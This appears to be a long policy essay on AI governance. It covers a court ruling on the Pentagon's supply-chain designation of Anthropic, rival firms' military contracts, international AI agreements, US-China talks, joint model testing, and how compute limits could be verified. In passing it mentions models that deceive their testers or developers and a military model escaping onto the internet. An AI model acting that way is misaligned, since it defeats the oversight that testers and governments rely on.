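Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The court reviewed only the supply chain risk designation under section 4713, which can apply to "any person" who manipulates a product so as to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

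According to the majority, Anthropic's conduct includes alignment training. The company trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing some tasks, and these had blocked government users' requests more than once. The majority also pointed to the dispute over the overseas military operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Anthropic replied that it has no hidden access to its models and can't shut them down remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using systems "trapped in amber", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that reports on AI disputes. Lin thought the Pentagon could protect itself by testing each new version. But an army that rejects an update because of its restrictions has to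 keep using an older model while its rivals upgrade. Testing also might not reveal every situation in which a model will refuse. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On the majority's reading, every frontier developer arguably manipulates its product in a way that denies some of its functions, because every one trains its models to refuse some requests. The statute still requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority applied the second condition leniently, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every way each contractor might use Claude.

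The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. The department had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. Because the company had been able to object and had not changed his mind, the majority decided that any earlier lack of notice had done no harm.

The two courts used much the same timeline but reached opposite conclusions on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, yet the Pentagon had still given it a large contract and acted only after the rejection. Judge Lin inferred that the publicity was the cause, because nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the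 quarrel became public.

The timeline alone can't show whether the government punished Anthropic for refusing the term or for criticising it, because Amodei did both in the same public statement. Michael's remark about the press supports Lin's view. So does the breadth of the punishment, since banning contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic did nothing to make military software safer. The majority can answer that it was not reviewing the order to contractors, and that Hegseth's deadline on 24 February was about the contract term.

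The rulings conflict less on the statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has a narrower definition. So Anthropic won its case under one law but remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the other.

### Judge Henderson's dissent and the petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in section 4713. She concluded that, read alongside those terms, it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying that Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She rested her dissent on that ground and did not rule on free speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly says she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

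Both readings have some support in the text. Congress used broader words in 2018 than in section 3252, replacing "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and the majority gave effect to those changes. But the broad reading covers a lot of ordinary business. A software company that disables a program when its licence expires also denies a function, and few people would call that a threat to national security. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

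Henderson also warned that whichever company took Anthropic's place would have to accept Hegseth's terms or "risk being designated a national security threat". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, likewise warns of new uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that follows this advice may drop Claude from civilian work that the designation doesn't cover.

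On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have the same three judges or the full court rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

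The case was still pending in November. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

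### What other companies accepted

Elon Musk's xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and the part of the contract it published allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the published wording tied those limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, the company added more explicit language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

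Google reportedly accepted similar terms for classified work in April. According to press accounts, its contract says the models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

These agreements rely to different degrees on contract wording and technical controls. Anthropic wanted firm prohibitions but, according to the court, had no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI accepted weaker wording but said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards in place and involve employees with security clearances. If those controls work, OpenAI may be better able to notice or block a forbidden use than Anthropic was. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how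 much OpenAI's engineers can see on a classified system, or what they could do if they saw the models being used to surveil Americans.

A limit that only repeats the law changes when the law does. If the Pentagon relaxed its directive on autonomous weapons, a contract tied to that directive could allow more uses the same day, unless the contract specified the older rules. Anthropic's prohibitions would have stayed the same until the company agreed to change them.

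### Can a usage policy limit the state?

The policy was less powerful than both sides made it sound. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, but the Northern District of California found that the policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic would probably have learned that an officer had broken the rules only through a leak, and could then have sued or stopped supplying new models. Trained refusals are a stronger limit because they work even when the developer isn't watching, but the Pentagon can find many of them in testing and reject the model.

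The best evidence for a veto is Michael's testimony about a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. As Lin noted, Anthropic was offering to relax a limit, and a flat prohibition would have been stricter. But the offer still meant that a private company would decide, possibly during a battle, whether the military could do something that Congress had not forbidden.

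Some people call the policy an unaccountable veto, and others call it too fragile to matter. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how many good suppliers there are. If several companies sell comparable models, the Pentagon can reject one company's conditions and buy elsewhere, so the policy is an ordinary condition of sale and does little to protect the public. If one company is far ahead, the Pentagon can't easily avoid its conditions. They protect the public better, but they also give an unelected executive real power over the armed forces.

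In early 2026 the market was closer to the first situation. Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms within days or months, so the military could still obtain a capable model for the uses Anthropic had refused. The refusal did cause the Pentagon some difficulty. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, kept negotiating after the designation and remained interested in Mythos, which suggests that the alternatives were not perfect substitutes. The refusal also made the surveillance question public. Otherwise, the terms on which the military buys AI might have stayed in private contracts.

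Several companies that insisted on the same limits would be much harder to replace than one. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, so the idea has some support among its rivals' staff. But the designation made it riskier for other companies to insist on those limits. Anthropic told the court that the measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and a smaller developer might not survive such a loss. Even if the full court sides with Henderson, a supplier that insists on limits can lose its contract, because both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose its vendors.

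The two limits also rest on different kinds of authority. A developer is well placed to say that its model is too unreliable to select and attack human targets, much as an aircraft maker can set a maximum speed. It has a weaker claim to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept, because that is a question about rights. But under an "any lawful use" term, voters don't decide that question either, because the Pentagon's own lawyers interpret the law first and courts may never hear about a secret programme.

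Congress could resolve much of this without giving any company a say over operations. It could require agencies to get a warrant before doing bulk analysis of data they have bought about Americans, or make the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons a legal duty that officials can't waive. "Any lawful use" would then exclude the uses the statute forbids, whichever company supplied the model.

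## Whom existing international AI agreements bind

A warrant requirement passed by Congress would bind only American agencies. Governments that worry about each other's AI need agreements between states, and they have made many since 2023. Most of these call for either developers to be careful with civilian models or armies to be careful with weapons, and few are meant to be legally binding.

| Agreement | Who makes the commitment | Legally binding? | Military and security use | Who joined |
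|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States, for public bodies first | Yes, once in force | Defence excluded, national security optional | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU has ratified |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | States | No | No commitments | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Developers | No | Not mentioned | 16 organisations, later 20 |
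| Paris statement, 2025 | States | No | No commitments | About 60 countries, without the US or UK |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | States | No | No commitments | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Nobody; both are forums | No | Excluded | Open to all UN members |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | States, for their armed forces | No | Covered | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia |
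| General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | States | No | Covered | 159 votes for, 2 against |
| REAIM summit document, 2026 | States, for their armed forces | No | Covered | 35 states, without the US or China |
| US-China nuclear statement, 2024 | Two presidents | No | Nuclear weapons only | US and China |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Two governments | No | Unclear | US and China |

### A treaty that starts with the state

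The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which countries outside Europe can join, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was not written to prevent the severe risks of frontier models, though some of its duties could help.

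Article 3, the treaty's scope clause, requires each country that joins to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, the country must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's main chapters to companies as well or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. This was a compromise between the United States and some other non-European governments, which resisted binding rules for companies, and the European Commission, which wanted companies covered.

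The Dutch government's treaty database lists declarations from three parties so far to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the main chapters to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify any. The EU will apply the chapters to companies through its AI Act, so the treaty probably adds little to what European companies already have to do.

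If a country makes Ukraine's choice, a tax office that uses a model to pick people for audits must assess the risks, keep records and give people a way to challenge the result. A contractor that runs the model for the tax office has the same duties. But a bank that uses the same model to turn down loans has only the duties that the government considers appropriate, which might be those of existing consumer law. California's SB 53, by contrast, imposes duties on developers but not on government users.

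The treaty does not extend this to the security services. A country is "not required" to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. This condition gives people little extra protection, because human rights law already bound those services. National defence is outside the treaty altogether, with no such condition. The treaty covers the police in ordinary criminal cases, as the EU AI Act does, but it covers an intelligence service that runs the same software only if the government chooses to apply it.

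Another exception, which matters more for frontier models, covers most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A model that deceives its developers during training would therefore usually fall outside the treaty, whether the developer was a company or a ministry.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members such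 as Norway, Switzerland or Britain. China and Russia have not signed. The United States signed under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify soon, because President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that his country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

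Even if it were in force, the treaty would have no court of its own. Its members would report to each other at a conference, and each country would set up its own oversight body.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The agreements that deal most directly with frontier models came out of a series of summits. In the Bletchley Declaration, agreed at a summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognised that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China rarely sign the same text on AI safety, but both signed this one. The declaration gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and governments promised little more than to study the risks together. A month later, the House of Lords committee that examined AI in weapons observed that the summit had not covered defence.

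Later summits attracted more countries and dealt less with safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, both joined China and more than 80 others in endorsing a declaration mainly about sharing the benefits of AI. A government can endorse such a declaration without changing anything its own agencies do.

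The most specific promises in the series came from developers. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. None of the three American state laws on frontier models goes that far. But each developer chooses its own thresholds, and no one can enforce the promises.

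The signatories included Zhipu in China, Naver in South Korea and Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute. The institute is a state body that made the same promises as OpenAI, which suggests that similar commitments could work for other government laboratories. However, its published models are civilian, and a security agency would find it much harder to publish its thresholds.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that tests frontier models, compares the policies published by twelve companies. The policies define dangerous capabilities, protect the model's parameters from theft and set conditions for halting deployment. The commitments make no exception for government customers, so a signatory should apply its framework to a government version too. They also let developers keep sensitive details from the public and share them with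 their "home governments" instead. The home government may therefore know far more about a model's dangers than other countries do, and may also be the customer.

In September 2026 the White House obtained new promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the four-point plan centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. All six signatories are American companies, so the plan places no duties on foreign developers or the US government.

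### Separate forums for civilian and military AI

The United Nations deals with civilian and military AI separately. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the "non-military domain". The panel summarises research for governments but does not recommend policies. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing its members. At the Dialogue, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, governments discuss AI and the co-chairs write a non-binding summary.

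This limit made the panel easier to create, since armed forces had no reason to oppose it. The limit also excludes important evidence, because the panel's mandate lets it study whether commercial models deceive their testers, but not how an army's models behave.

Military AI has its own meetings and texts. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version also included a provision for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed did not.

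A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, has lost support among the major powers:

- In The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action.
- In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not.
- In the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome. Neither the United States nor China was among them.

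At the A Coruña meeting, the Dutch defence minister described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind rivals that don't accept them. Defenders of the state exemption cite the same fear in domestic debates.

More countries support the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject. In December 2024 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. But such resolutions are recommendations, and this one restated duties that states already had. Negotiations on autonomous weapons under a 1980 treaty could produce binding limits, but they require consensus, so a single military power can block a ban.

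The civilian and military agreements leave some risks uncovered. Suppose an army downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to break into foreign networks. The Seoul commitments apply to the original developer, if it signed them, but not to the army. The Council of Europe convention does not cover defence. If the army's government has endorsed the Political Declaration, the army should test the model and be able to shut it down, but no outsider has a right to see the test results. A company doing the same work in California might have to publish a safety framework, if its model were large enough, and report a loss of control to the authorities.

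### China's proposals for a world body

China supports global AI rules more openly than the United States does. In its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked states, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. The initiative does not explain what that would require and, like China's earlier papers on autonomous weapons, places no duties on the Chinese military.

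In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. An action plan released at the same time covers computing infrastructure, data, technical standards, energy use and help for developing countries. Under the plan, public bodies should also set a good example in their own use of AI. The plan contains no limits on military use, so the proposal would leave out the armed forces, much like Western governments' own civilian agreements.

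President Xi Jinping repeated the call for shared rules and standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, EconoTimes reports. China also formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. The partnerships could give China more influence over technical standards. They would do more for international safety if the partners also agreed on how to test frontier models. China's content standard would be a poor starting point for that agreement.

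### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have accepted one clear limit on their own military use of AI. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only the final decision, not software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response, although a president with minutes to decide might depend on both. It also gives neither country a way to check whether the other complies.

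The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports such talks, though it acknowledges that former American officials and others are sceptical of them. It argues that people can misuse a powerful model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, regardless of where it was built.

Talks resumed under President Trump, who met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Both governments have an interest in keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals, and it is easy for them to agree on this aim because it doesn't restrict either government.

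The US and China held the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials are well placed to discuss companies and chips but have no authority over either army. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

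Neither announcement defines an incident, so the channel could carry a warning about a military model that had escaped onto the internet, or it might be only for accidents at companies. Two days before the November meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports separately from the AI channel. That memorandum may provide the better route for warnings about military AI, because officers on both sides would handle them.

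The latest meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced a new understanding on military AI, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described it in two ways, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

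Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. The broad version would seem to forbid this, while the narrow one would allow it. Neither version would necessarily have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where a human appears to have made the final decision using bad data. To prevent that kind of failure, an agreement would have to cover what the human must check before approving a target.

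It is also unclear how far China has committed itself. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but describes no specific safety mechanism. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. For now it rests mainly on what an American official said in a television interview. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

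In these talks, unlike in most civilian AI agreements, Biden, Trump and Xi directly discussed their own armed forces, even though their countries were rivals and the talks achieved little. The summits had asked companies to restrain themselves and left armies out. Leaders may find military limits easier to discuss when only two governments take part and the text is short and leaves the difficult questions open.

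### Testing models across borders

The division between companies and the state already affects joint testing. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, whose technical staff test frontier models. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of such institutes. China is not a member and has a separate body for international contacts on AI safety.

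The institutes mostly work through agreements with developers. A company gives an institute access to a model before release so that the institute can test it for dangerous abilities, and the company may fix any problems the institute finds. CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The American and British institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The wider network's first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that every member could download.

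Security agencies take part in some of this work as experts. For example, CAISI's predecessor set up a task force in which American defence and intelligence staff helped test models for national security risks. But the institutes' published agreements are with companies, and none appears to give a foreign institute access to an agency's own system. British testers who know the public version of Claude well may know nothing about how Claude Gov behaves on an American classified network. Allies might not find out if reducing Claude Gov's refusals had dangerous side effects.

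The American government, as well as the company, can decide whether foreign institutes see the public versions early. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the government's June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models suspended "all access" by foreign nationals, which seems to have covered even British government testers. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

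Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI gave only a small group of trusted partners early access to GPT-5.6, and it told the government who they were. A broad release followed approval in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Whether a foreign institute could be one of these partners matters for joint testing. The testing framework that officials finished in August under Executive Order 14409 might settle this, since The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) had reported that it would clarify who could have access to advanced models. But the framework was still unpublished in October, so Conner's question about foreign governments remained open.

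There is no public sign that the framework has stopped joint testing. It could leave allies' access unchanged, require approval for each model or limit access to a few close partners such as Britain. An unwritten practice of asking permission would have much the same effect as a rule, because companies have seen what an export letter can do. Governments without early access would have to rely on American test results or wait until release, when criminals could also start using the model.

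CAISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight models in 2025 without needing China's agreement, because anyone could download them. Chinese testers cannot examine the internal workings of the leading American models in the same way, because the developers keep the weights private. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models openly, American testers would lose that advantage.

Before the Shenzhen meeting of the US-China dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would not require either country to give the other access to its models. Shared methods would help each country test its own companies' models more reliably, and its army could use the same methods in secret. Neither country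 would learn from the exchange whether the other's army had done so.

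## Whether a safety agreement that exempts the state can hold

When governments try to negotiate limits on frontier models, some officials will say that no agreement is possible unless it exempts their security agencies, because no army will let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. Critics will answer that such an agreement leaves out the actor most able and most motivated to break it. A state has money, secrecy and power over companies, and it stands to gain by breaking the limits while its rival keeps to them.

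If both claims are true, no agreement on the most dangerous models is worth much. There is some reason to doubt the first claim, since treaties on warships, missiles and poison gas all bound armed forces. But such treaties are rare, for reasons that matter for AI.

### Inspectors see more than they came for

Two rivals that both build weapons often end up no safer than if neither had, and much poorer. The usual explanation for why they so seldom agree to stop is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors see enough, but that this would also make the state easier to attack. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

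They set this out in a model of bargaining between a state that might arm and a state that monitors it. Secret cheating doesn't pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- τ is the probability that monitoring detects cheating in a given period.
- λ is the probability that the cheating succeeds in that period, and k is what it costs.
- G is the cheater's gain from having the new weapon instead of being caught.
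- S is the most that the deal can offer a state for complying.
- δ discounts the future.

The left side is the cheater's expected loss from exposure, whether by monitoring or by the finished weapon itself. The right side is the expected gain minus the cost. The more a weapon would shift the balance of power, the higher τ has to be.

Inspections can also reveal too much, and the monitoring state may then prefer to attack or build up its forces instead of keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating.

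Iraq in the 1990s shows what happens when there is no such overlap. The government obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of a security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes. The same office guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its refusals as a sign of guilt. An exempt data centre could lead to the same mistake, because outsiders can't tell whether a state is hiding a violation or protecting legitimate secrets.

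Better-designed inspections can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such visits to its own sites. American negotiators later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. In 1987 the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

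The best argument for a state exemption also comes from Coe and Vaynman. They argue that inspections reduce a state's security only slightly when the sites belong to civilian firms with no military role, and much more when they belong to the army. By this reasoning, governments should find it easier to open a commercial data centre to inspectors than a military one. Each party would have to monitor the exempt sites with its own satellites and spies. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, which worked because nobody could hide a battleship under construction.

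The line between company and army is less clear in AI, however. Cloud companies run classified work for governments, so inspecting their sites could also expose state secrets. A government might then ask to exempt parts of company sites too.

### Where data centres and model weights fall

The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting other secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, that closer look reveals more about a state's other activities.

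Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are highly integrated and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. In recent decades the dead zone has contained cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. States have limited almost none of these by treaty. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

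A technology can become easier or harder to limit by agreement as its military and peaceful uses become more or less distinct. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the same Soviet boosters and launch sites served both warheads and spacecraft. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspections. Satellites became harder to limit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

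Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. They reason that only access to a system's inner workings would reveal its purpose, and that no army would allow such access. But their argument is about AI in general, and an agreement could limit something narrower.

Data centres are fairly easy to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or analysing drone footage. American officials had the same problem with nuclear plants in 1967. They could often locate the plants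 from outside, but one official wrote that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

Limits on a model's weights, or parameters, would be even harder to verify. The weights are a file that someone can copy in secret, and the same file can serve a hospital or an army. An army would also refuse to show its weights to a rival, who might steal them or study them for weaknesses. An agreement that limited who may possess certain weights would therefore fall deep in the dead zone.

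An agreement on frontier training has better prospects because few organisations do such training, and it occupies thousands of chips for months. Frontier training partly resembles nuclear technology, for which states accepted intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology as having military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, but as little integrated into militaries and civilian economies. The resemblance is limited because the chips that train a model can also run one, and an army that relies on AI every day will have large clusters for reasons unrelated to training.

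### An illustration: choosing where to cheat

An exemption can do more damage than its size suggests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above a certain size, and inspectors catch a forbidden run at a covered site with probability p = 0.8. All sites are equally large, and the state owns a share e = 0.25 of computing capacity, which is exempt.

| Where the forbidden run takes place | Chance that inspectors catch it | In this example |
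|---|---|---|
| Any site, with no exemption | p | 80% |
| A site chosen at random | p(1 − e) | 60% |
| An exempt site chosen on purpose | 0 | 0% |
| A covered site, because exempt sites are too small | p | 80% |
| A company site that the state takes over and exempts | 0 | 0% |

The third row is the one that matters, because nobody who plans to cheat picks a site at random. It stays at zero however small e is, as long as the run fits in the exempt sites. The second row, where the agreement loses only a quarter of its force, applies only if the site is chosen at random.

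Exempting the state can also end deterrence abruptly. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by a researcher in the field, uses the rule that violators are deterred when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty is 100 and the gain from a successful run is 50, an 80 or 60 percent chance of detection deters the violator, but if the exemption reduces that chance to zero, no penalty is large enough.

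Foreign intelligence, for instance a spy on the staff, can raise the chance of detecting a violation at an exempt state site somewhat above zero. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds that such methods can detect large sites and unusual energy use or chip imports, but are poor at finding violations in software. At a declared military data centre, the size, energy use and chip imports are all legal, so detecting them doesn't reveal a violation. The exemption also means that finding a large cluster closed to inspectors no longer proves a violation, as it would if every large cluster had to be open.

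In the fourth row, the hopeful case, exempt capacity is too small for the forbidden run, so the violator has to use a covered site and faces the full 80 percent. Whether capacity is too small depends on the size of the run and how long the violator can wait. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, needs about 2.9 million chip-days. An exempt site with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to complete it. The same site could complete a run of 10^24 operations, which some proposals would forbid, in about a month.

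A violator could also do most of the work at exempt sites and the rest at a covered site, where it would look like ordinary business. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, total exempt capacity matters, rather than the size of the largest exempt site.

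The last row describes a state that can requisition company sites, as the United States might under the Defense Production Act. The government can then make the share e whatever it wants. If the agreement exempts state sites, a government can take over a data centre and send the inspectors home without breaking the rules. If the agreement covers state sites, sending the inspectors home is an open breach, and the other side can respond before the training run has finished.

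A government can also interfere without taking over the site. If national regulators inspect the site, the state that wants the forbidden run also controls p. The working draft therefore treats a government and all its companies as one party, since they may collude.

### What the nuclear precedent supports

Proposals for AI safety agreements usually take nuclear safeguards as their model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 exempts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from its ban on nuclear weapons. All other members accept inspections of their peaceful nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whether a company or a ministry owns it. The treaty is therefore not a precedent for rules that bind only companies, although the five exempt states include the two leading AI powers, the United States and China.

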